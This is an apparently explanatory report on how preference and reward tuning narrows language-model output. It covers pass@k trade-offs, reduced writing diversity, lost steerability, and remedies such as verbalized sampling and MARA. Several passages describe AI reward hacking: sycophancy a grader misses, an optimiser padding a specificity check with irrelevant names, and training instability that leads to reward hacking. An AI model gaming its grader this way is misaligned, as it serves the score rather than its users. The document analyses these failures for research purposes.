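Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company responsible, which described its explanation in the second as an early assessment. OpenAI published no comparison of the model with and without the feedback signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

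After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. In May 2025, its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. By October, OpenAI had created a set of test conversations about emotional reliance and used it to compare versions of ChatGPT's default model.

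In the system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI says it also trained the model to be less sycophantic, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. That may work well, but a model trained against a grader can learn to be sycophantic in ways the grader misses, so a release test needs a different grader.

None of the checks described in OpenAI's two accounts of the episode measures how much answers differ from each other. A user trial would not reveal a loss of variety either, if each person liked the answer they saw and could not tell that everyone else had seen nearly the same one.

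### Protecting a quality or rewarding it

Developers can respond to an exposed quality by protecting it or by adding it to the score. The rows below use the ten units of effort to compare where the optimiser ends up in each case.

| Rule added to the score for polish | Polish | Specificity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Specificity must be at least 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Charge of 0.1 × (p − 3)² for leaving the starting point, p = 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
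| Bonus of 0.9 per unit of specificity | 10 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Bonus of 1.1 per unit of specificity | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |
| Bonus of 2 per unit of specificity, up to 4 units | 6 | 4 | 4.9 |

A constant bonus fails whether it is above or below 1, because every unit of effort goes wherever it raises the score more. A bonus that stops at 4 units gives the same result as the floor. The result therefore depends on whether the incentive ends once there is enough of the quality. With a floor it always does, but with a score term it does only if someone designs it that way.

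A floor still depends on how the quality is measured. Suppose an automatic check estimates specificity by counting names and numbers, and a unit of effort produces either one relevant detail or two irrelevant ones. With a floor of 4 details, the optimiser spends two units on irrelevant names and eight on polish. The text contains no relevant details, and its true value is 0. An unlimited bonus of 1.1 per detail is worse, because all ten units go into irrelevant names, leaving none for polish. The floor limits the effort spent on gaming the check but does not prevent gaming.

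*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classifies the ways a proxy can go wrong, all of which can occur when developers add a quality to the score. The weight may be wrong, as with the constant bonuses. The proxy may measure the wrong concept, as when it counts names instead of useful detail. Or it may cover too narrow a range of cases. For example, a reward for variety among answers to the same prompt would miss stock phrases that recur across different prompts.

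Attempts to correct for length show the trade-off in practice. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared ways of stopping reward models from favouring long answers, including a penalty of 0.001 points per character. They used a small reward model to label preference data with and without the penalty, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' answers with its own.

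The penalty shortened the average answer from 2,193 to 1,571 characters. The win rate adjusted for length rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. The drop may partly reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. It may also mean that the penalty removed useful material along with padding, since it depends only on length.

Shinoda and colleagues' own method fixes certain neurons in the reward model at their median values instead of adding an opposing term. These neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, are the ones whose activity follows length, bold text and similar features. With the same reward model, both win rates rose, to 41.9% and 50.1%. The adjusted rate rose less than it did with the penalty, but without lowering the other rate.

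Unlike a floor or a bonus, a KL penalty protects qualities that nobody has thought to name. It penalises any change from the reference model, so it preserves that model's faults as well as its strengths. It also measures only distance from that model. In the table, a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.1 would have stopped the optimiser at the ideal split, but the developer could not have learned this from the score or the penalty.

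Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL divergence, not a fixed coefficient. Their software raised β when the divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, by at most 2% per update. This makes the penalty behave like a limit, though someone still has to set the target. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, and the team dropped it. "Collapse" there seems to mean a breakdown of training and not a loss of variety, but the developers faced the same choice between protecting against collapse and getting a higher reward.

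A release test isn't used in training, so the model can't learn to satisfy it directly. Repeated use weakens this protection. If each faulty model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and developers submit twenty, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Tests also become less useful as models approach a perfect score. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says that its recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, so the test is no longer useful for detecting small changes.

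A human veto can catch a fault that no test covers, as the expert testers nearly did with GPT-4o. It works only if the organisation will act on an impression even when the test results are good. To catch a loss of variety, the people with the veto also need to read several answers to the same request. Reading twenty would show that they all tell the same story, whereas someone who tries the model on fifty different tasks may find every answer excellent and miss the repetition.

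Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest another approach: people keep changing the objective. At each step, the score covers the attributes whose improvement would add the most value for the resources used. In the effort example, that means rewarding polish when p is 3 and specificity when p is 8. Under their assumptions, this guarantees an improvement at each step if the agent wastes nothing and people revise the score before conditions change too much. People must also know the current level of every quality they care about, including those the score leaves out.

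## Who loses when the output narrows, and who gains?

People who ask a question once and act on the reply usually gain from narrowing, as long as the model concentrates on good answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with verifiable rewards. The share of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, that it solved at the first attempt rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, so the chance of a wrong answer fell by more than a third. Someone who reads only one answer loses little when the alternatives disappear, especially since many of them were mistakes.

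Part of the improvement is in presentation. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the gain from short training to better instruction following and to answers being placed where the checker can read them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly improves formatting, while longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning. A program that reads the output needs a consistent format, but a person could often have found the answer without one.

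### Many attempts at a hard problem

A programmer with a set of tests, or a mathematician with software that checks proofs, can discard wrong answers cheaply and needs only one right answer. The usual measure for this situation is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves each in 10% of attempts. After tuning, the model solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second.

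| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| 32 | 96.6% | 50.0% |

The tuned model is far better for someone who asks once, but from the seventh attempt onwards the base model is better.

For any one problem and a given k, pass@k depends only on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model that drops one of two correct methods keeps the same score if it uses the other often enough. So if a tuned model falls behind its base model at large k, its chance of success must have dropped on some problems. Training that rewards correct answers can cause this when the model applies habits that work on most problems to problems where they fail, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of a geometry problem that only coordinates can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that easy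 prompts benefit from sharpening, while prompts at the edge of a model's ability need variety.

The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions of the same models tuned with verifiable rewards. The tuned models solved more problems on every mathematics benchmark when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images, although the programming comparison started from models that had already had some tuning.

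The distribution of success rates explains the crossing. On Minerva, tuning a 7-billion-parameter model increased both the number of problems it solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. A user could not undo the loss by raising the temperature. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the tuned model's entropy matched the base model's, the tuned model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

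Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, had the opposite effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. In Olmo 3, however, imitating two teacher models removed most of the variety from the answers. These results come from different model families, but together they suggest that a model can write more uniformly and still solve more problems. So for people who draw many samples, low variety is a warning sign but not itself a loss.

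### Can reinforcement learning teach new solutions?

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the tuned models' solutions and that training only made those solutions more likely to appear. A smaller test supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the model without reinforcement learning solved all 29, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct.

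In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. When an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, a tuned 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every K they tested, up to 1,024.

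Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the base models' advantage in mathematics. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest school problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On harder competition problems the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guesswork is unlikely to explain the base models' advantage in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

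Wen and colleagues also prove that training with GRPO tends to make valid reasoning more frequent. GRPO is a common algorithm that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The proof assumes that valid reasoning leads to a right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, and that the group contains both successes and failures. The second assumption excludes problems on which every attempt fails, which are the ones in dispute. The model learns nothing from them because all the answers get the same reward.

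#### Results from 2026

Chen and colleagues accept that ordinary training lowers pass@k at large k but reject the conclusion that the model learns nothing from it. The table gives their results for the model described above, before and after training with GRPO.

| Attempts | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, tuned | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
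| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

On MATH-500, anyone who samples eight answers would do better with the base model. At 256 attempts, the base model solves 16 more problems. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, it solves two more, which is too few to establish much by itself.

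The proposed explanation starts from the eight attempts that the model makes at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, each attempt probably has about a 1/8 chance of success, and the chance of 256 failures in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it continues to narrow the output. Late training therefore does little for people who take a single answer and considerably harms those who sample many. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

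After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some changes in both directions would occur by chance, because a problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256. The researchers found stronger evidence that reinforcement learning does not have to reduce the number of problems a model can solve. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks.

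*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. Across five models, ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 percentage points. At least three of the five had been tuned before the experiment, so they may have had less to lose. A modified procedure raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, but it included a few solutions written by a teacher model, so the gain does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

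Two further studies try to explain when new abilities appear. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning improves pass@128 only if pretraining covered the task lightly and the training problems are at the edge of the model's competence. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on artificial tasks that combine several simple steps. Models that could perform every step reliably still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to work.

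*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved. It sets out one argument that reinforcement learning cannot extend a model's abilities because it never introduces token choices from outside the base model's distribution. This argument is too broad. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, so the argument would imply that it can already solve every problem. Qu instead asks whether a solution turns up within a feasible number of attempts. If a base model finds a solution once in 100,000 attempts, a user who draws 256 answers has a 0.26% chance of seeing it. If tuning raises the success rate to one in two, that user gains a solution they would almost certainly have missed before, whether or not researchers call the change learning.

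These studies compare each model with itself before tuning, so tuning is clearly what harms people who draw many samples. The size of the harm is less certain. At 256 attempts, it ranges from almost nothing in Cai and colleagues' average to 9.8 points in one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, which used an older algorithm on olympiad problems. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

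### Writing with a model's help

When many people send a model the same request, the answers they receive differ from each other only as much as the model's answers to that one prompt vary. If 30 pupils asked for a metaphor about time, and the models produced river metaphors as often as in Schaeffer and colleagues' larger collection, about 27 pupils would receive one.

Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a tuned model. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less varied than essays written alone, but those written with GPT-3 were not. The similarity came mainly from the text that InstructGPT contributed, while the passages people wrote themselves were as varied as in essays written alone.

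This is direct evidence that tuning, and not just having an assistant, can make different people's writing more alike. However, a result that falls short of significance does not prove that GPT-3 had no effect. As with Janus's comparison of OpenAI models, the base model was also probably not the tuned model's exact ancestor, so the two may have differed in more than tuning.

The best-known study of creative writing is *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, by Doshi and Hauser (2024). They asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with access to these ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But these stories also resembled each other more than the stories written without access to the ideas.

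The result is a social dilemma, in which a choice that benefits each person leaves the group worse off. A writer who wants a better story has reason to accept a model's help, but readers of the whole collection find less variety. Writers may also lose if they compete on originality, since a good idea is worth less when other entrants have received similar ones.

Doshi and Hauser did not include a base model, so their experiment shows an effect of using a model but cannot show whether tuning caused it. Any shared source of ideas, such as a book of writing exercises, might make stories more alike. The same limit applies to Sourati and colleagues' finding that model rewriting reduces differences between texts, and to evidence from academic writing. Slocum and colleagues cite an analysis by Kobak and colleagues (2024), which found that words ChatGPT favours became far more frequent in research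 papers after its release. That increase shows how widely researchers use ChatGPT, but not which stage of its training made it favour those words.

Both writing experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. They support the claim that what benefits one writer can make a whole collection less varied, but they don't show how large the effect is today.

### Minority views

Preference tuning can make a model give the majority view almost every time, so it can misrepresent people who disagree even if it learned from an accurate record of their preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine asking how best to reduce income inequality, when 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and the rest are split between three other policies. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the tuned model would almost never suggest the policies that the other 45% favour.

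In *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether models can reproduce the differences between people's concepts. They used models to simulate groups of individuals on tasks such as associating colours with words, then compared the variation within each simulated individual with the variation across the group. No model was as diverse as people. Preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than versions tuned only to follow instructions.

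That comparison supports the claim that preference tuning causes some of the loss. However, simulated individuals are not users, and a narrow range of colour associations does not necessarily mean a narrow range of political or moral views.

#### Losing the ability to switch sides

A one-sided default does limited damage if users can override it. Suggesting a recipe with meat, for example, does little harm if the model stops when the user mentions being vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, therefore measured both how much a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective (default collapse) and how well the model can adopt a perspective when the prompt asks for it (in-context steerability).

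The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The values fall into six pairs, such as individualism and collectivism. For each pair, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions to train one copy of a model toward each value. They then told the models to answer according to one value or the other, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

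The table gives Llama-3.1's averages on questions not used in its training. Written answers are scored from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 expresses the side named in the row as strongly as possible.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows instructions toward both sides | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% |
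| Written answers: trained side, no instruction | 4.00 | 6.09 |
| Written answers: opposing side, when instructed | 6.28 | 5.12 |

The 50% and 4.00 come from averaging over copies trained in opposite directions. The losses were nearly the same for questions about work and family, two subjects the researchers had left out of training.

The loss was much smaller when the model wrote its own answer. A score of 5.12 is still on the side the user requested, whereas in multiple choice the model chose the trained side almost regardless of the instruction. So the fall from 88% to 0.9% occurred partly because the training and the test used the same kind of question. The smaller decline is a better guide for ordinary conversation.

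Both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF caused these effects. After RLHF with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions, compared with 90% at a coefficient of 0.02. Steerability declined during training at every coefficient, and faster when the penalty was weaker. The RLHF measurements are less reliable, because many of the models put most of their probability on text other than the two answer letters.

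A model may ignore an instruction because it cannot recognise what the instruction requires, or it may recognise this and still not comply. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise which answer matched the requested value. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the collapsed models on recognition questions, both recognition and steerability recovered to more than 90%, while the default barely changed. The similar wording of the two kinds of prompt may partly explain the recovery, but the result means a developer can keep a preferred default without giving up steerability.

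Because only the training changed, the experiment shows that tuning can cause both kinds of harm. It doesn't show how much harm users of deployed models suffer. Developers rarely train a model on just one side of a single disagreement, and Dierking and colleagues say their experiments are not meant to describe deployed systems.

Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion. Sorensen and colleagues, cited by Dierking and colleagues, found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a wide range of tasks. In their tests, a model sees a few of a person's answers and has to predict how that person would answer another question. Examples of a user's unusual views may therefore influence a tuned model less than its base model.

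## What preserves or restores variety, and at what cost?

Users of a finished model can change only the prompt and the sampling settings, while its developers can also change the training objective or data. Prompting takes few resources and works on models that outsiders cannot retrain. Changes to training take more, and most require someone to decide in advance which answers are good enough or which differences matter.

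### Why a higher temperature helps little

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for every token, including the many that have only a few acceptable options. Suppose a model has narrowed to a 90/10 split between two plots. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 changes the split to 83/17, a modest improvement. But suppose also that, for every other token in the story, the model spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over ten acceptable options and the other 0.1% evenly over 50,000 unacceptable ones. At 1.4, the unacceptable options' share rises to 7.6%, and the chance that a passage of 100 tokens contains none of them falls from 90% to 0.04%.

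Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, describe the trade-off in terms of precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible under the target distribution, and recall, the share of the target distribution that the output covers. In a simplified setting, they prove that precision falls as the temperature rises. Recall commonly rises at first, then drops below its value at a temperature of 1 because unacceptable text displaces acceptable text.

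Slocum and colleagues collected stories about doctors from a model tuned with DPO, and two written at a temperature of 1.4 show that a high temperature can produce both variety and incoherence. One introduced a new doctor, Dr. Amari, and her sister, while the other returned to Dr. Amelia and broke down into fragments of computer code.

Verine and colleagues suggest training for recall first, then lowering the temperature to regain precision. Their modified training losses improved recall in most of their experiments, but this is a remedy for developers. Users can fairly safely raise a low temperature back to 1, since this only restores the probabilities the model learned. Raising it much above 1 adds errors faster than it adds ideas.

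### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a change to the prompt called verbalized sampling. It needs no training and no access to the model's internal probabilities.

1. A standing instruction tells the model to write five possible responses to each request, and to give each one a numeric probability.
2. The instruction also tells the model to sample either from the full distribution or from its tails, where every response should have a probability below 0.10.
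3. The user's request follows unchanged, for example for a short story about a bear.
4. A user who wants more than five responses repeats the call and pools the results.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. A request for a joke therefore produces one stock joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities produces a varied set. They argue that this set approximates the distribution the model learned in pretraining. To check this, they asked for the names of US states. Direct requests kept producing the same few states, such as California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text.

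That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model writes the stated probabilities as text rather than reading them from its internal state, and it may have learned that people write about California more than about Wyoming. It has no comparable information about how often people write each possible story about a bear.

Verbalized sampling raised the semantic diversity of poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than their smaller versions. Lowering the probability limit in the instruction increased variety further.

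The model has to write five answers even for someone who needs only one, and quality drops if it has to write too many at once. Each answer in a list also depends on those before it, which is how tuned models avoided repeats in West and Potts's lists of random numbers. Zhang and colleagues pooled answers from several calls, which should expose some repetition between lists. If all the pupils in a class keep the first answer on their lists, the class may still gain much less variety than the averages suggest.

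An outside test supports the main result. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with their own training method in *PRISM* (unrelated to the prompt set of the same name). They gave two small instruction-tuned models 100 prompts from each of two writing benchmarks and collected 30 responses per prompt. In the table, diversity is the mean embedding distance as a percentage, and quality is a score out of 100 from two language models acting as judges.

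| Model and benchmark | Diversity, direct | Diversity, verbalized | Quality, direct | Quality, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WritingPrompts | 30.2 | 42.1 | 36.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BookMIA | 18.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WritingPrompts | 29.9 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BookMIA | 16.7 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 35.0 |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and quality rose too. Both models are much smaller than most that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the method doesn't depend on a very capable model.

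### Can a prompt undo a change in the weights?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", which appears to contradict these results, but their experiment supports only a narrower claim about switching off written reasoning. They made the Olmo 3 Think models skip that reasoning, left the request unchanged and sampled one answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues changed the request to ask for several answers with probabilities, and the Olmo experiment provides no evidence about that method.

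Changing the prompt may restore variety even when the collapse is in the weights. The distribution of answers depends on the prompt, so tuning can narrow the answers to a plain request while a different request can still produce others. The poems that Matthews and Hamilton collected are consistent with this, since the models had learned thousands of rhymes that they rarely used.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the disputed question in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on stories that begin "Once upon a time". They requested the stories in three ways: directly, after a round of brainstorming, and several at a time with an instruction to vary them. Another language model labelled each story on eight attributes, including location,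 genre and the main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels.

Asking for several stories at once, a method similar to verbalized sampling, raised the entropy, but no prompt made the tuned models as varied as their base models. The gap widened with model size, because larger base models were more varied than smaller ones while larger tuned models were mostly less varied. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that large models benefit more from the right prompt, since they may have more unused variety to recover.

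Prompting can therefore restore some of the variety that tuning removed. Researchers could find out how much by running verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, whose training is known, and applying the measures that Karouzos and colleagues used.

### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

For developers, the simplest change to the objective is to weaken or replace the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training with verifiable rewards, reviews attempts to remove the penalty, use a forward KL or another divergence, or vary the penalty's strength during training. These changes can improve pass@k but, according to the review, often make training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or fewer correct first attempts. The review may overstress these problems, because the paper proposes its own alternative.

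GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and adjust the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives good but unlikely answers a bonus that cancels the reference model's bias. A developer first sets a threshold τ that separates good answers from the rest. In each batch, the software finds the good answer that the reference model considers most likely and uses it as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

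$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards, and training continues as usual.

In an example with β set to 0.01, three answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each has a reward of 1. The first answer is the anchor and keeps its reward. The second gets 1 + 0.01 × log(0.5/0.3), or 1.005, and the third gets 1 + 0.01 × log(0.5/0.2), or 1.009. At the optimum, these bonuses multiply the second answer's weight by 5/3 and the third's by 5/2, so each of the three answers has a probability of one third. Because β is small, this requires changing the rewards by less than 1%.

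GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. MARA needs a KL penalty, because its bonus vanishes when the penalty's weight, β, is zero. Many training recipes that use verifiable rewards no longer include that penalty.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold, τ. If the third answer earned 1.1 and τ were 1.0, MARA would cut its reward to 1.009 and erase its advantage. If τ were 1.1, only the third answer would reach the threshold, and MARA would change nothing. For tasks without an automatic check, the researchers set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

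Long texts pose a harder problem. At the optimum, every text above the threshold has the same probability, and most ideas have far more clumsy phrasings than natural ones, so the model could end up writing mostly clumsy text. If a reward model wrongly passes a strange text, that text earns a larger bonus the less likely it was. Training limits the damage because it can reward only texts that the model produces, but a developer would not want the model to reach this optimum.

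### Separate weights for the two parts of the penalty

Soft Preference Learning, the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. With η as the weight on entropy and β as the weight on the pull toward the reference model, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\eta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

and its optimum is

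$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\eta}\Big)$$

Setting η equal to β gives the ordinary objective. Raising η alone weakens both the reference model's bias and the effect of reward gaps. With a neutral reference model and η and β both at 0.1, a response that 60% of raters prefer makes up 98% of the output. Raising η to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 60%, matching the raters.

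The ratio η/β works like a temperature for whole texts. It never changes which of two texts is more probable, whereas a token-level temperature can. Slocum and colleagues used their method to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at a ratio of 2. The model's two sample stories featured different doctors, one with her mother and one with her younger sister. Neither story contained stray code, although the second confusingly brought in an estranged brother.

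Across their chat tests, each gain in diversity reduced quality less than the same gain from token temperature. The extra variety also raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. Quality still fell when η was high, possibly because some disagreement between raters is error. The best results came from values of η between β and 1. A developer must retrain the model to change η, whereas a user can change the sampling temperature at any time.

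### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often the answer appears in the sampled group. This method, called inverse probability scaling, is meant to offset the larger updates that common answers receive.

Suppose a model writes ten correct responses, of which five give answer A, three give B and two give C. The scaled reward is 1/0.5 = 2 for each copy of A, 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 for each copy of B and 1/0.2 = 5 for each copy of C, so each answer receives the same total reward of 10. An ordinary GRPO update then uses these scaled rewards.

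In the simplified model that Sinha and colleagues analyse, each answer's logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

Here z is the answer's logit, p its current probability and r its reward. The rates for the three answers are −0.5 (from 1 − 0.5 × 3), +0.1 and +0.4, so the first answer becomes rarer and the others more common until each makes up a third of the output. More generally, training converges when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

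Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with several equally high-reward regions. In two dimensions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one of the four regions despite an entropy bonus. The scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with 16 regions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The researchers also report less collapse in reasoning tasks and molecule design, with performance at least as good as before.

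Making probability proportional to reward is a weak way to favour quality, because an answer with half the reward of another still appears half as often. The outcome also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Rewards of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 give the three answers nearly equal shares, but subtracting 1 from each gives the third answer all the probability. The same shift does not affect ordinary reward maximisation.

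The method also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for a final number or a molecule, but almost every long story is unique, so all the stories in a group would have the same frequency and the scaling would have no effect. If a mathematics problem has one correct result, all the ways of reaching it count as one outcome, so the method does not preserve variety among them.

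The table compares the ideal outcomes for the three answers when β is 0.01. In the last two columns, the third answer has a reward of 1.1 and the others have 1.0. Inverse probability scaling is shown without a KL penalty.

| Objective | Shares, equal rewards | Shares, third answer slightly better | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | 50 / 30 / 20% | 0.01 / 0.01 / 99.98% | 1.100 |
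| MARA, τ = 1.0 | 33 / 33 / 33% | 33 / 33 / 33% | 1.033 |
| Soft Preference Learning, η = 0.1 | 35 / 33 / 32% | 23 / 21 / 56% | 1.056 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 33 / 33 / 33% | 32 / 32 / 35% | 1.035 |

Every alternative gives up some reward when one answer scores higher than the others. This makes the output worse only if the 0.1 gap in score reflects a difference in quality. Soft Preference Learning is the only alternative that still clearly favours the higher-scoring answer while regularly producing the other two.

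### Preferring rare good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes which answers it compares. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method then marks the most unusual answer scoring above a reward threshold as preferred, and the least unusual answer scoring below a threshold as rejected. An answer is unusual if it differs substantially from the model's other answers.

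Suppose the first story appears five times among the acceptable answers, the second three times and the third twice, while most of the poor answers repeat one cliché. The training pair then uses the third story as the preferred answer and the cliché as the rejected one. Picking the highest-scoring answer instead might select the first story every time.

Since the preferred answer only has to pass the quality threshold, the model learns from answers that are not the best available. If the threshold is low, the model could learn to be odd instead of original. It can also learn to exploit any automatic measure of unusualness used in training.

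Each preference pair contains one good answer and one poor one, so it doesn't specify how probability should be divided among several good answers. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a target for that division in agents, which are models that complete tasks through a series of actions. They return to an intermediate point in a successful run, have a stronger model try other actions from there, and record which ones succeed. To set the target, they take the square root of the reference model's probability for each successful action, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 42%, 32% and 26%.

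On two game-like benchmarks and a shopping task, the trained model succeeded more often and found more distinct solutions than models trained with DPO or with two adaptations of *Diverse Preference Optimization*. All the methods used the same branching data. To collect it, the researchers needed tasks they could rewind and a model with 122 billion parameters to help train one with 1.7 billion.

### Broader examples for imitation

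Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to draw supervised fine-tuning examples from several models with different training, rather than from only one or two teacher models. They expect this to slow the loss of variety but doubt it would raise the final level, though their two Olmo 3 routes are weak evidence for that.

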